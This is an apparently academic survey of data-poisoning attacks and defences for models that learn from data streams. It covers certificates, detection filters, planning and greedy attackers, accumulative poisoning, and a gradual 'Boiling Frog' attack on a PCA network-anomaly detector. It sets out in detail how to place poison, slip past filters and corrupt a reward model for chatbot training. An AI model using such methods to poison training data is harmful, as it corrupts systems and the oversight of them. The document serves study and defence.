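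The poisoned stream looks just like a clean one. If the true value is 10 and an attacker adds 1 to every observation, the result is identical to clean observations of a true value of 11. If the true value can change, the developer needs other information, such as data known to be clean, to tell whether a move from 10 to 11 is an attack or a real change.

With unbounded noise, if each task's poison has variance M, averaging over T tasks can reduce the variance to M/T at best. If M grows as fast as T, the variance of the average never goes to zero.

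Neither proof needs an adaptive attacker, although the game allows one. The attacker can decide before the first task to add a constant Δ or independent random noise, so repeated access alone is enough to prevent convergence here.

The theorem concerns only some problem instances, and only methods that learn by penalising distance from the old parameters. Even when the error does not converge to zero, the harm may be small, since the error might settle at a small Δ. The theorem does not cover methods that store and replay old examples, although replay would not help in the one-parameter example, where every stored observation would contain the same shift.

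### Telling an attack from a correction

When attacks are infrequent, the developer can try to detect and undo them. An unusually large update may come from poison or from a clean task that is correcting earlier poison, so size alone is an unreliable sign of an attack. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification avoids this confusion by combining the last two updates to cancel the influence of the older model.

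In the one-parameter case, this amounts to recovering the last two observations from the updates and comparing them. The score is

d = |[w(t) − w(t − 1)]/[1 − a(t)] − a(t − 1)[w(t − 1) − w(t − 2)]/[1 − a(t − 1)]|

which simplifies to |y(t) − y(t − 1)|. Suppose the true value is 10, earlier poison has moved the model to 20, and both weights are 0.5. Two clean observations of 10 move the model to 15 and then to 12.5. The last update is −2.5 and the score is 0. If the second observation is instead a poisoned 20, the model moves from 15 to 17.5. The update is the same size, but the score is 10.

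When the model has many parameters, the method uses the curvature of the loss to do a similar cancellation. It flags a score much higher than recent ones. Since the poison could be in either of the last two tasks, the developer returns to the model from before both updates.

Hu and Duan prove that this works for linear regression when the attacker changes only the labels, the data keep providing enough information in every direction, and training weights past tasks suitably. With K poisoned tasks, the excess risk is at most of order K²/T for a fixed probability of false alarms. An attack of size about √T can go undetected, but each task has about 1/T of the weight in the final model, so one such attack adds an error of about 1/√T, or 1/T after squaring.

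In experiments on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets, the training images were split into 100 tasks, 10 of which were poisoned. The method detected every attack, and on CIFAR-100 the accuracy stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. But the CIFAR-100 attack was crude, adding 10 to every feature of every image in a poisoned task. The method's score measures the change between neighbouring tasks, so an attacker who shifted every task by the same amount, or increased the shift slowly, would be much harder to detect.

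When noise is frequent, rejecting poisoned tasks would mean rejecting nearly every task, so Hu and Duan instead have the developer restrict parameter changes more strongly in the directions where noise does the most damage. Information helps the attacker here, because it lets them put the whole budget into the most sensitive direction instead of spreading it over all directions. The proof that the defence improves the convergence bound covers only a special case in which the set of vulnerable directions stays the same.

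In these tests, iCaRL, which replays stored examples, resisted occasional shifted attacks better than an ordinary penalty-based method, because it kept training on clean examples from earlier tasks. It did considerably worse under frequent noise.

### A bound that covers every adaptive strategy

Bose and colleagues fix the poison fraction ε and the set of examples the attacker may submit, then compute a certificate that holds for any strategy the attacker uses. They measure the average harm over a very long run, so the average includes all the intermediate models.

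They treat the attack as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The state is the model's parameters, θ, and the action is the poison example, z. The learner receives z with probability ε and a clean example otherwise, and the update rule then produces the next state, θ′. The attacker has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current θ, not on the model's earlier history.

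It is usually impractical to find the best strategy exactly, since there are infinitely many possible values of θ. Bose and colleagues therefore use a dual problem, which gives an upper bound without finding the strategy. Choose any function λ(θ) and calculate

B = the largest value, over all allowed θ and z, of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

Here ℓ is the harm from the current model and E is the expected value. We can think of λ as the value of a given model state to the attacker. An attacker may accept less harm now to move the model to a state that does more harm later, and the change in λ accounts for this.

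Because B is the largest possible value, the harm at every step satisfies

ℓ(θ(t)) ≤ B + λ(θ(t)) − E[λ(θ(t + 1))]

When we take expectations and add these inequalities over many steps, all the λ terms cancel except the first and last. Dividing by the number of steps makes those two negligible, provided λ doesn't grow without limit, so the average harm is at most B. Any choice of λ gives a valid certificate, though a poor choice makes the bound loose.

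The running average makes a simple example. Let clean data have mean 0, let the attacker send any z up to R, and let harm be the displacement θ. Choose λ(θ) = θ/η. The expected next parameter is (1 − η)θ + ηεz, so the expression inside B becomes

θ + [(1 − η)θ + ηεz]/η − θ/η = εz

This is at most εR. The current θ has cancelled out, so the attacker gains nothing by observing it. A scheduled attacker who always sends R reaches the bound in the long run.

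The calculation also works for a detector whose permitted region moves with its centre. If z can be as large as θ + r, choosing λ(θ) = θ/[η(1 − ε)] gives a bound of rε/(1 − ε). This is Kloft and Laskov's limit with ε in place of ν.

### Tests of the certificates

Bose and colleagues use the certificate to choose training settings as well as to evaluate them. They look for settings that give a low loss on clean data and a low certificate, averaged over several related datasets, because the developer doesn't know the real data distribution in advance.

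Their test on mean estimation uses Gaussian data in 20 dimensions. The defence adds random noise to each update, with the shape of the noise chosen using 10 example distributions. On 50 new distributions, the defence gave much lower error than training without one. This is puzzling, because the noise shouldn't improve the worst case. An attacker who can see the data and the model could act as if the noise were absent, and the independent noise would then only add to the squared error. The improvement may depend on the specific attacker simulated.

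The image classification experiments used linear models trained to distinguish pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. In one case, the settings were chosen using pairs such as 4 versus 9 and 3 versus 8, then tested on 1 versus 7. Certificates were computed for ε from 1 to 5 per cent, and three attacks were tried. Two of these used the current parameters to find damaging examples, and the third flipped the label of an arbitrary example. The measured loss was always below the certificate. The loss from the strongest possible attack must lie between the two, so a wide gap could mean either that the certificate is loose or that the tested attacks are weak.

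The remaining test uses HelpSteer, a dataset of chatbot responses scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Bose and colleagues use BERT, an existing language model, to turn each prompt and response into a list of features, and train a linear model to predict the score. A reward model like this can guide a chatbot's training, so users who submit dishonest ratings could influence the chatbot. The reward model was vulnerable when learning rates and penalties were poorly chosen, according to both the certificates and the attacks, and better settings gave lower certificates.

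All these certificates cover linear models only. In the HelpSteer test, BERT doesn't change, and the certificate doesn't extend to a chatbot trained with the resulting reward. The calculation also assumes clean data keep coming from the same distribution. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work because the general bound applies to it but is hard to compute.

### Limiting time instead of quantity

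Wang and Feizi assume a limit on how early an attack starts or how long it lasts, but not on how much poison it uses. Their defence, temporal aggregation, limits the influence of data from any one period by combining the predictions of several base classifiers. Suppose twelve classifiers each learn from a different month's data and vote on whether an email is spam. If the vote is 10 to 2, poison confined to three months can change at most three votes, leaving a majority of at least 7 to 5. Poison lasting four months could produce a tie. If each classifier learned from several overlapping months, a short attack would affect more of them and the guarantee would be weaker.

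Wang and Feizi prove guarantees of this type for earliness and duration. The developer can calculate them for each input from the base classifiers' votes. A nearly unanimous prediction can withstand a longer attack than one decided by a close vote.

Bose and colleagues classify this attacker as one-shot because it poisons a stored dataset, even though the poisoned examples have different dates. But the guarantee covers every possible change to the data within the time limit, so it should also hold against an attacker who watches the models and adapts during that time, as long as the clean data don't change in response to the models.

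The two kinds of certificate protect against different attackers. Someone who floods the system with poison for a week may exceed any reasonable limit on ε, but temporal aggregation can still protect predictions that have a clear majority among the base classifiers. A limit on duration gives no protection against an attacker who contributes 1 per cent of the data every month for years, because the poison eventually reaches all the base classifiers. The certificate of Bose and colleagues still applies in that case if the model is linear.

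## Experiments on models that learn from a data stream

Between 2018 and 2023, several research groups built attacks on models that update as data arrive, and measured the harm. They mostly used small classifiers and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. The attackers differed in how much of the stream they knew, how far ahead they planned and how often they observed the model.

### Knowing the order of the data

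Wang and Chaudhuri's clairvoyant attacker targets online logistic regression, a linear classifier that takes one gradient step after each example. The attacker may rewrite at most K of the stream's 400 examples. The learner limits every feature to the range from −1 to 1, so a single example with huge values can't ruin the model. The attacker tries to raise the error rate of either the final model (the semi-online goal) or all the models along the way (the fully-online goal).

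To choose the poison, the attacker needs to know how changing an early example affects a later model. Changing x(i) alters θ(i+1), which alters θ(i+2), and so on, so the attacker multiplies the effects together:

∂θ(t)/∂x(i) = [∂θ(t)/∂θ(t−1)] × … × [∂θ(i+2)/∂θ(i+1)] × [∂θ(i+1)/∂x(i)]

The attacker then repeatedly nudges the chosen examples in the direction that does the most harm. Deciding which examples to change is harder, because with K = 40 there are about 10⁵⁵ possible sets.

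Wang and Chaudhuri try three shortcuts. The incremental attack repeatedly changes the single example that currently has the largest effect. The interval attack tries runs of K consecutive examples and keeps the best run. The teach-and-reinforce attack spends part of its budget at the beginning of the stream and spaces the rest evenly after that.

They compare these attacks with an offline attack and with flipping K labels. The offline attack designs K points for an ordinary stored dataset and puts them at random positions. The data were synthetic two-dimensional clusters, MNIST digits (1 versus 7), FashionMNIST pictures (sandals versus boots) and Spambase, a collection of emails. Without an attack, the learner was more than 90 per cent accurate on all four datasets.

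The best online attack lowered accuracy, averaged over eight runs, more than either baseline did. All the attacks had less effect on the synthetic clusters. The incremental and interval attacks were generally best at damaging the final model, and teach-and-reinforce was best when the attacks were judged on every model learned along the stream.

The best positions for the poison depended on the learning rate. The table shows where the incremental and interval attacks put most of it.

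| Learning rate at step t | Only the final model counts | Every model counts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start, or spread out |
| Slow decay, proportional to 1/√t | End | Start, or spread out |
| Fast decay, proportional to 1/t | Start | Start |

In the earlier running-average example, late poison did the most damage to the final model because later updates had reduced the effect of early poison. With fast decay, the learning rate at the 400th step is 1/400 of its initial value, compared with 1/20 with slow decay, so late examples have little effect. Reducing the learning rate over time therefore limits the damage from late poison, but it also limits how much later clean examples can undo early poison.

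All the online attacks worked better with fast decay than with the other two schedules. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect this is because the resulting model depends heavily on a few early examples. They suggest averaging recent models instead of using the latest one, but did not test this.

The online attackers beat the offline one because they knew the order of the data and designed their poison for the update rule. They worked out all their changes before training began, so their advantage doesn't show whether reacting to the model helps.

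### Filters against an attacker who knows only the past

The follow-up study by Wang and colleagues gives the learner a filter that discards suspicious examples before they can affect the model. They test three filters:

- The norm filter rejects any example too far from the origin.
- The centroid filter rejects any example too far from the average example with the same label.
- The slab filter looks only at the direction that separates the two classes. If the class averages are μ₊ and μ₋, an example x with label y gets the score |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ(y))|, and the filter rejects high scores.

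The norm filter was the weakest. Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker can get past it by repeatedly sending small examples that point from the current model towards the target model. Each example reduces the remaining distance to the target by at least a fixed proportion, so getting ten times closer takes only a fixed number of extra examples. A strict enough slab filter can make some targets unreachable, however many examples the attacker sends.

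The attacker also has to choose the size of each example. Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 0.5, the attacker wants it to be 1, and η = 1. One example of size 1.629 is enough. If the filter accepts only examples of size 10, the attacker needs at least 8 of them, and at size 20, at least 551, because logistic regression changes very little in response to an example it already classifies with great confidence. If the only permitted size is 2.5, the first example moves the parameter past the target to about 1.06, and further examples move it further away. An attacker who knows the current parameter can calculate the right size.

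In tests where only the final model mattered, Wang and colleagues added 80 to 200 poison examples after the clean data. The slab filter could block the attack while keeping 70 to 80 per cent of clean examples. An attack designed for stored datasets did poorly, even though the researchers tried 100 random orderings of its poison and reported the best result.

The fully-online attacker, who knew only the past, injected poison at randomly assigned positions that made up 10 per cent of the stream. The attacker was adaptive because they read the current model before each injection and used it to calculate the poison. The measure of harm was the share of clean examples that the learner misclassified as they arrived.

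The slab filter again did best and the norm filter worst. The centroid filter beat the norm filter on the breast cancer, MNIST and FashionMNIST data but not on IMDB film reviews. Most of the lowest error rates came from filters that kept 70 or 90 per cent of the clean examples, since stricter filters removed too much of the data the learner needed. The slab filter kept errors low even with 20 per cent poison.

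The models made the most errors on the film reviews and the fewest on the breast cancer data, which has only nine features. Two proofs help explain why. Both allow one poison example for every ten clean ones and use the norm filter.

In one experiment, every input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. A single clean example contains everything the model has to learn, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10 per cent of clean examples.

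The other has 10,000 features, and each clean example involves only one of them. The attacker reads the model, picks 1,000 features whose weights are not yet negative, and lowers all of those weights with one poison example. The sum of the weights falls by at least √1000/2, or about 15.8, while ten clean examples raise it by at most 5.2. With a probability above 99 per cent, the learner misclassifies at least half of the first million clean examples.

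The centroid and slab filters depend on a clean reference dataset that the attacker cannot change, and they stay fixed during the attack. If real data drifted, the developer would have to update the filters, perhaps using data the attacker had influenced. The attacker could then shift the filters, as happens with Kloft and Laskov's moving ball.

### Planning several steps ahead

None of these tests compares an attacker who plans with one who only reacts. Zhang and colleagues do. Their control problem has three parts:

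- The state is the current model θ(t) and the clean example z(t) about to arrive.
- The action is the example a(t) that the attacker puts in its place.
- The running cost is the distance between the model and the attacker's goal, multiplied by a chosen weight, plus the size of the change from z(t) to a(t).

The attacker tries to minimise the total running cost, in which each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. A low total means the attacker got close to the goal without making large changes.

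The best action depends on future examples, which the attacker doesn't know. The planning attacker therefore uses past examples to imagine a future:

1. Observe the current model and the incoming example.
2. Draw a pretend sequence of future examples from the data seen so far.
3. Calculate the best series of poison examples for that sequence.
4. Send only the first of them.
5. Observe the new state and plan again.

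Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the attacker practises on simulated streams before the attack and learns a rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule then stays fixed, but the attacker still observes the state at every step. This method doesn't require a formula for how the model updates.

The synthetic test uses numbers drawn from two clusters, centred on −1 and +1. The learner starts with estimated centres of −2 and +2, which would normally move inwards, and the attacker wants to push them out to −3 and +3. The table gives each method's total cost over 500 steps, and how much of the clairvoyant attack's improvement over no attack it achieves.

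| Attacker | Total cost (lower is better for the attacker) | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 | 0% |
| Greedy | 3372 | 11% |
| Planning | 1265 | 99.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1267 | 99.5% |
| Clairvoyant | 1256 | 100% |

The greedy attacker sees the same model as the planner but minimises only the current step's cost. A simplified calculation with one centre shows why this works so badly. Suppose the centre is 1 unit from the attacker's target. The test gives squared distance a weight of 10 and uses η = 0.01. Moving the incoming point by p towards the target adds p² to the cost and moves the centre by 0.01p, which reduces the distance cost by about 0.2p. The net change, p² − 0.2p, is lowest when p = 0.1, so the centre moves by only 0.001.

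However, that movement fades by only 1 per cent per update, and the attacker discounts each later step by another 1 per cent. If the distance stays near 1, the total benefit is about 50 times as large, since 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50. The attacker then minimises p² − 10p by moving the point by 5 instead of 0.1. The planner in the experiment did make large changes early, and later needed only small ones to hold the centres in place.

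Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in ten tasks with real data. Five used logistic regression (on banknotes, breast cancer, fetal heart monitoring, sonar signals and MNIST), and five used clustering (on students' knowledge, breast cancer, seeds, hand postures and MNIST). Each attack lasted 300 steps. In every task, the clairvoyant attacker did best and the greedy attacker did only slightly better than no attack.

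The planner matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven tasks where it planned 80 steps ahead. In the other three, computing time limited it to 20 steps, and reinforcement learning beat it. In several tasks, the planner's accumulated cost was higher than the greedy attacker's for roughly the first 50 steps, then fell below it as the planner's early actions took effect.

The planner performs better than the theory would suggest. Zhang and colleagues prove that not knowing the true distribution adds a cost of at most γGe/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, G is the highest possible cost of one step and e is the error in the estimated distribution, on a scale from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 9,900Ge. Since the total cost can't exceed 100G, the bound is useful only when e is below about 0.01.

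These experiments show that an attacker who plans ahead hardly needs to know the future data. They don't measure how much that attacker gains from observing the model, because they include no attacker who fixes a plan at the start and follows it without observing the model. Such an attacker might have done nearly as well in the synthetic test, because with η = 0.01 and clean data that have a standard deviation of 1, a running average typically strays only about 0.07 from its expected path.

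The attackers could also change every example in the stream, with a penalty only for the size of the changes. In the real-data tasks, both the initial model and the target were random. The results therefore measure how well an attacker can steer a model, but not how much damage someone with a few fake accounts could do to a working classifier.

### When a greedy attacker does well

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, found that greedy attacks can be nearly as good as clairvoyant ones. Their attacker changes labels instead of inputs. If the clean label is y and the attacker wants the model to predict y*, the learner receives

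(1 − a)y + ay*

so a = 0 leaves the label alone and a = 1 replaces it completely. The attacker pays for the distance between the model's predictions and the target, and pays an amount proportional to Ca² for changing labels. A low C means that changing labels is cheap, so Margiotta and colleagues use 1/C as the strength of the attack.

Their greedy attacker looks only one update ahead, but it multiplies the next model's distance penalty by a number chosen to reflect how long the effects of one update last. That number is 50 for a linear model in their experiments. The greedy attacker of Zhang and colleagues lacked this weighting, so the two results are compatible. An attacker has to account for later updates but may not need to plan them in detail.

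Margiotta and colleagues compare this attacker with a constant one, who picks the best fixed value of a by simulating the attack beforehand. In this report's terms, the constant attacker is a scheduled attacker. With one example per update, the clairvoyant attack had the lowest running cost, the greedy attack had a slightly higher one, and the constant attack had the highest. They could not compute the clairvoyant attack for a two-layer neural network, but the constant attack was again the worst of the remaining attacks.

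This looks like evidence for the value of watching the model, but the greedy attacker also sees each incoming example before choosing a. For a linear model, their formulas allow us to estimate which of the two matters. Measure costs in units of the average squared gap between clean and target labels. With a constant a, the model settles a fraction a of the way to the target, so the running cost is

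½(1 − a)² + ½Ca²

This is lowest at a = 1/(1 + C). When C = 1, the attacker uses a = ½, the model settles halfway to the target, and the cost is ¼.

The greedy attacker instead chooses a larger value of a when the clean and target labels differ more on the current example. Let u be the squared difference for that example, divided by the average squared difference. The greedy rule is approximately a = (1 − d)u/C, where d is how far the model has moved towards the target, from 0 to 1. With C = 1, the model settles at d = 0.75 and the cost is about ⅛, half as much as before, if we ignore the model's random fluctuations.

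But once the model has settled, 1 − d stays close to 0.25, so the attacker could use a = 0.25u without looking at the model and do about equally well. In this case, nearly all the long-run advantage over the constant attack comes from seeing the incoming data.

The effect of batch size fits this explanation. When the attacker must use the same value of a for a whole batch, it can't adjust to individual examples. When C = 1, the greedy attack moves the average model 0.75 of the way to the target for single examples, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.50 for very large batches. If the attacker can choose a separately for each label, the average model moves 0.75 of the way at every batch size.

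### A sudden drop in accuracy

Suppose the clean model is linear with parameters w, and the target is its exact opposite, −w, which gets every yes-or-no answer wrong. A model that has moved a fraction d of the way from w to −w has parameters (1 − 2d)w. It gives the same answers as the clean model while d is below ½, but once d passes ½, the signs of all the parameters reverse and every answer is wrong.

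With very large batches, d = 1/(1 + C), so the critical attack strength is 1/C = 1. At C = 1.1 the parameters have shrunk to 0.05w but accuracy is still 100 per cent, while at C = 0.9 they are −0.05w and accuracy is zero. With small batches, random fluctuations make the drop more gradual.

Margiotta and colleagues also saw accuracy collapse in tests on real images. They used logistic regression and LeNet, a small neural network, to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, to distinguish cats from dogs. They updated only the last layer of the larger networks during training. They tested greedy attacks, without any defences.

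The critical value of C is hard to apply to a real system because C describes the attacker's preferences, which a developer can't observe. A developer could instead try to detect a shrinking gap between the model's scores for the two classes, since accuracy alone gives no warning.

The attack also becomes much harder when the attacker controls only some of the labels. With large batches and a poison fraction ε, the greedy attack reaches d = 1/(1 + C/ε). If C = 1 and ε is 10 per cent, d is only 0.09. To push d past ½, the attacker would need a to be more than 5, which turns a clean label of 1 into one below −9. If the learner accepts only labels between −1 and 1, an attacker who controls fewer than half of the labels could not reverse the model this way.

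### Preparing a model to fail later

A developer might watch a model's accuracy and stop training if it falls. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to get around this. During an "accumulative phase", the attacker poisons many batches in a way that barely affects accuracy but makes the model more vulnerable to one later batch, the trigger batch. The trigger batch then damages the model in a single update, before anyone can intervene.

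To see how this works, let L be the model's loss on ordinary test data and ℓ its loss on the trigger batch. After one gradient step on the trigger batch, the test loss is approximately

L − η(∇L · ∇ℓ)

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the test loss falls. The accumulative phase changes the parameters until the product is strongly negative, while keeping L low. An update on the trigger batch then makes the model worse, even if the batch contains only clean data.

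Pang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images. In their best-known result, accuracy fell from 82.09 to 27.66 per cent in one step, after 1,000 steps of preparation. Without preparation, a single poisoned batch reduced it only from 83.38 to 72.07 per cent. However, this experiment simulated federated learning, in which many participants train on their own devices and send model updates to a central server. The attacker altered the updates directly, which gives far more control than submitting data.

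When the attacker could alter only the training images, the effect was much smaller. With changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range per pixel, one poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.4 to 80.5 per cent. After an accumulative phase in which the attacker altered every image, the final step reduced accuracy from 81.2 to 70.1 per cent. To get a slightly larger drop, the attacker had to raise the momentum setting of the learner's training algorithm during the attack, which someone who only supplies data could not normally do. In another test, the attacker altered 10 per cent of each batch, and accuracy fell from 81.4 to 75.1 per cent.

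The attack was also harder to stop than ordinary poisoning. Gradient clipping limits the size of each update. In the federated test, a strict limit made a single poisoned batch almost harmless, but the prepared model still fell to 70 per cent accuracy. An even stricter limit gave better protection but slowed normal training. Four methods of detecting unusual images were less effective against the accumulative poison than against ordinary poison. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that the attack avoids conspicuous changes to individual examples by spreading its effect over many states of the model.

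A one-shot attacker who poisons a stored dataset would struggle to carry out this attack, because it depends on the order of the data and training usually shuffles them. It isn't clear how much the attack also depends on watching the model, because Pang and colleagues recalculate the poison from the current parameters at every step and never test poison planned in advance. Their method also uses the trigger batch throughout the preparation, so the attacker must supply that batch or know its contents in advance.

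### Comparing attackers on an equal budget

Each study changes something different between its attackers, so their results can't be combined into one estimate of what feedback is worth.

| Study | Attackers compared | How much they may alter | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chaudhuri | Clairvoyant, offline and label-flipping | The same number of examples | Use of the data's order and the update rule |
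| Wang and colleagues, fully-online tests | Several adaptive attackers | 10 or 20 per cent of the stream | How they calculate the poison |
| Zhang and colleagues | Greedy, planning, reinforcement learning and clairvoyant | Every example, at a cost | Planning and knowledge of the future |
| Margiotta and colleagues | Constant, greedy, reinforcement learning and clairvoyant | Every label, at a cost | Use of the incoming data, the model and the future |
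| Pang and colleagues | One poisoned batch, with or without preparation | One batch, or many | Repeated access and planning |

None of these experiments compares one-shot, scheduled and adaptive attackers that have the same number of injections and the same initial information. Margiotta and colleagues come closest, because their constant and greedy attackers minimise the same objective function. But the greedy attacker may alter labels more or less than the constant one does, and it also sees the incoming data.

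A cleaner test would run Zhang and colleagues' planner twice on the same stream. One attacker would replan after every step, while the other would fix all its changes at the start. Both would have the same past data and the same limit on total changes, so any difference in harm would come from feedback. Repeating the test with a less predictable stream, or with a filter that changes during the attack, would show when feedback matters most.

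The attackers in these experiments also had better access than most real attackers would have. An attacker that uses reinforcement learning can work without a formula for the update rule, but Zhang and colleagues still gave theirs the model's current parameters at every step and 1,000 clean examples to practise on. An attacker who sees only a model's answers would have to estimate the model's state, and might do so wrongly.

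The learners in these experiments update after each example or small batch, so the attacker gets hundreds or thousands of chances to respond. A developer who retrains once a week gives the attacker only about 52 chances a year, and so far fewer opportunities to correct a mistake. But each weekly update may change the model much more, so seeing the new model could help the attacker more than it did in these experiments.

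## Replayed retraining cycles in anomaly detectors

Researchers can study weekly retraining without waiting weeks by replaying recorded traffic or sensor readings. They train a detector on the first stretch of data, run it on the next, then retrain it and repeat, adding poisoned data between retrainings. Replaying the same recording without the poisoned data gives a baseline.

In the best-known experiments of this kind, a group at Berkeley and Intel attacked a detector for large computer networks. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports early results, and *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives a much fuller account. The detector and the recorded traffic both date from 2004, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments show clearly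 how gradual poisoning works.

### How the detector defines normal traffic

Abilene, a research network in the United States, had 12 hubs. Every five minutes, the detector received the traffic volume on each of 54 links, so one measurement is a list x of 54 numbers. The detector was meant to detect denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a victim with traffic. A flood enters the network at one hub and leaves at another, raising the volume on every link along the way. Nelson calls the traffic between a pair of hubs a flow.

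Normal traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most, and on Abilene four directions accounted for most of the variation. Let c be the average measurement and let the columns of V be those four directions. The detector raises an alarm when

‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − c)‖² > Q

Multiplying x − c by I − VVᵀ removes the part that lies along the four normal directions and leaves the residual. Q is a threshold calculated from the residuals in the training data. A flood usually leaves a large residual because it raises traffic on an unusual combination of links.

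Before the flood, the attacker sends harmless extra traffic, called chaff, along the same flow. If the chaff makes that flow vary enough, the directions PCA uses to model normal traffic tilt towards that flow, and the later flood leaves a smaller residual.

A two-dimensional example shows why the timing of the chaff matters. Suppose normal traffic varies only horizontally, with a standard deviation of 1, the detector uses one direction instead of four, and a flood of size δ points straight up. On clean data, the normal direction is horizontal and the squared residual of the flood is δ². Now the attacker adds vertical chaff with a standard deviation of b. If the chaff is random and b is less than 1, the horizontal direction still has the most variance, so the normal direction doesn't move. (The chaff still helps the attacker a little by enlarging the training residuals, which raises Q.) But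 if the chaff rises and falls in step with normal traffic, all the data lie on a line of slope b. That line becomes the normal direction, and the squared residual of the flood falls to

δ²/(1 + b²)

With b = 0.5 this is 80 per cent of its original value, and with b = 1 it is half.

### Poisoning a single week

Nelson tested three attackers. Each poisons one week of recorded traffic, and the developer then trains the detector on that week and uses it on the next week's traffic. The uninformed attacker sends chaff at random times. The locally informed attacker watches the link where the chaff enters and adds more when the link is already busy, much like the synchronised chaff in the example. The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can inject chaff anywhere.

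To measure the harm, Nelson simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the test week's 2,016 five-minute periods, and calculated the share of floods that the detector missed. The table gives the results when chaff raised the average traffic on the poisoned links by 10 per cent.

| Attacker | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| No poison | 3.67% |
| Locally informed | 28% |
| Globally informed | 38% |

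The uninformed attacker did worse than both informed ones. The 2008 abstract by Rubinstein and colleagues gives a lower figure for the locally informed attack, a rise from 4 to 24 per cent, and Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* gives a sevenfold rise for the same amount of extra traffic. The three versions roughly agree on the size of the effect. The 10 per cent increase in traffic applies only to links that the poisoned flow crosses, so traffic across the whole network rises by less.

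All three attackers are one-shot, but they differ in what they know. The globally informed attacker could add chaff to any link, but Nelson calculated that the best plan was to add it only to the links of the target flow. The gap between 28 and 38 per cent therefore comes mainly from better information about traffic, and an attacker who can watch a single link gets most of the benefit of full information.

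Poisoning also reduced the number of false alarms, so an operator watching the alarm rate would have seen fewer alarms, and Kloft and Laskov's limit on the false-alarm rate would not have caught this attack.

### Raising the poison week by week

A sudden increase in traffic may itself attract attention. Nelson's "Boiling Frog" attack, named after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water, starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. Each cycle has four steps:

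1. The current detector examines the week's traffic, including the chaff.
2. The developer discards every five-minute period that the detector flagged.
3. The developer trains a new detector from scratch on the remaining traffic from that week.
4. The attacker increases the chaff for the following week by a fixed factor.

After the last poisoned week, the attacker stops sending chaff and launches the flood.

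This is a one-week sliding window, so chaff from earlier weeks can influence later detectors only through step 2. A detector trained on some chaff will flag less of the next week's slightly larger dose, so more of it gets into the training data.

Nelson tried weekly growth rates of 1, 2, 5 and 15 per cent. After three weeks, the detector missed half of all floods at 5 per cent growth, as the 2008 abstract also reports, and more than 70 per cent at 15 per cent growth. At the three slower rates, the detector rejected only about 5 per cent of the chaff. At the fastest rate, it rejected a lot of it at first, but after a month it accepted nearly as much as at the slower rates.

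The 5 per cent figure is a growth rate, not the total increase in traffic. Nelson's description of the results applies it to average traffic on the attacked links, so the increase compounds. The last column below gives the calculated total rise in traffic by the time the detector misses the stated share of floods.

| Attack | Floods missed | Rise in link traffic by then |
|---|---|---|
| Single week | 50% | 18% |
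| 5% growth for 3 weeks | 50% | 16% |
| 2% growth for 10 weeks | More than 50% | 22% |
| 15% growth for 3 weeks | More than 70% | 52% |

On this reading, the gradual attacker ends up sending about as much chaff per week as the single-week attacker. Over all three weeks, the 5 per cent schedule uses chaff equal to 31 per cent of a normal week's traffic on those links (5 + 10 + 16), compared with 18 per cent for the single-week attack. The group's 2009 abstract, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, presents the gradual attack as a way to use much less chaff. That is true of the jump from one week to the next, which is what an operator would be likely to notice, but apparently not of the total. (Elsewhere Nelson applies the growth factor to the chaff itself. But then 5 per cent growth would leave the third week's chaff only a tenth larger than the first week's, which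 is hardly a gradual attack.)

Another weakness of the comparison is that the single-week attacks used recorded traffic and the multi-week attacks used simulated traffic. Nelson had six months of Abilene recordings, but the traffic changed so much that the detector often worked badly from one week to the next even without poison. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had also found PCA detectors difficult to tune for real networks (*Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*). So Nelson generated artificial weeks with realistic daily cycles, random noise and occasional harmless surges, but no long-term drift.

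Nelson argues that steady traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so an attack that succeeds there would probably succeed on real traffic too. That seems reasonable for the detector, but drift could also make the attack harder. If normal traffic fell unexpectedly one week, the planned amount of chaff would stand out more, and the detector might reject it.

One could test how much the gradual build-up contributes by adding the third week's dose all at once to the same simulated weeks, with the same filter in place. If the detector rejected most of the chaff, the earlier doses would have been necessary, but if it accepted the chaff, they would only have made the attack less conspicuous.

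### The attacker never looks at the detector

The attack runs over many retrainings, but the attacker is scheduled, meaning that it fixes the growth rate at the start. Within each week, the locally informed attacker uses the current traffic on one link to decide when to send chaff, but never sees the detector's parameters or alarms. The results therefore show what an attacker can do with repeated access and some knowledge of the incoming data, but do not measure the effect of feedback from the model.

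Feedback could probably have improved the attack. Under the 15 per cent schedule, the detector rejected much of the early chaff. An attacker who could see this might have started more slowly, then sped up once the detector was accepting nearly everything.

### ANTIDOTE

In *Antidote*, the same group (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) used methods from robust statistics to build a more resistant detector. Ordinary PCA finds directions of high variance, and variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme points can have a large effect. ANTIDOTE instead finds directions with a high median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median.

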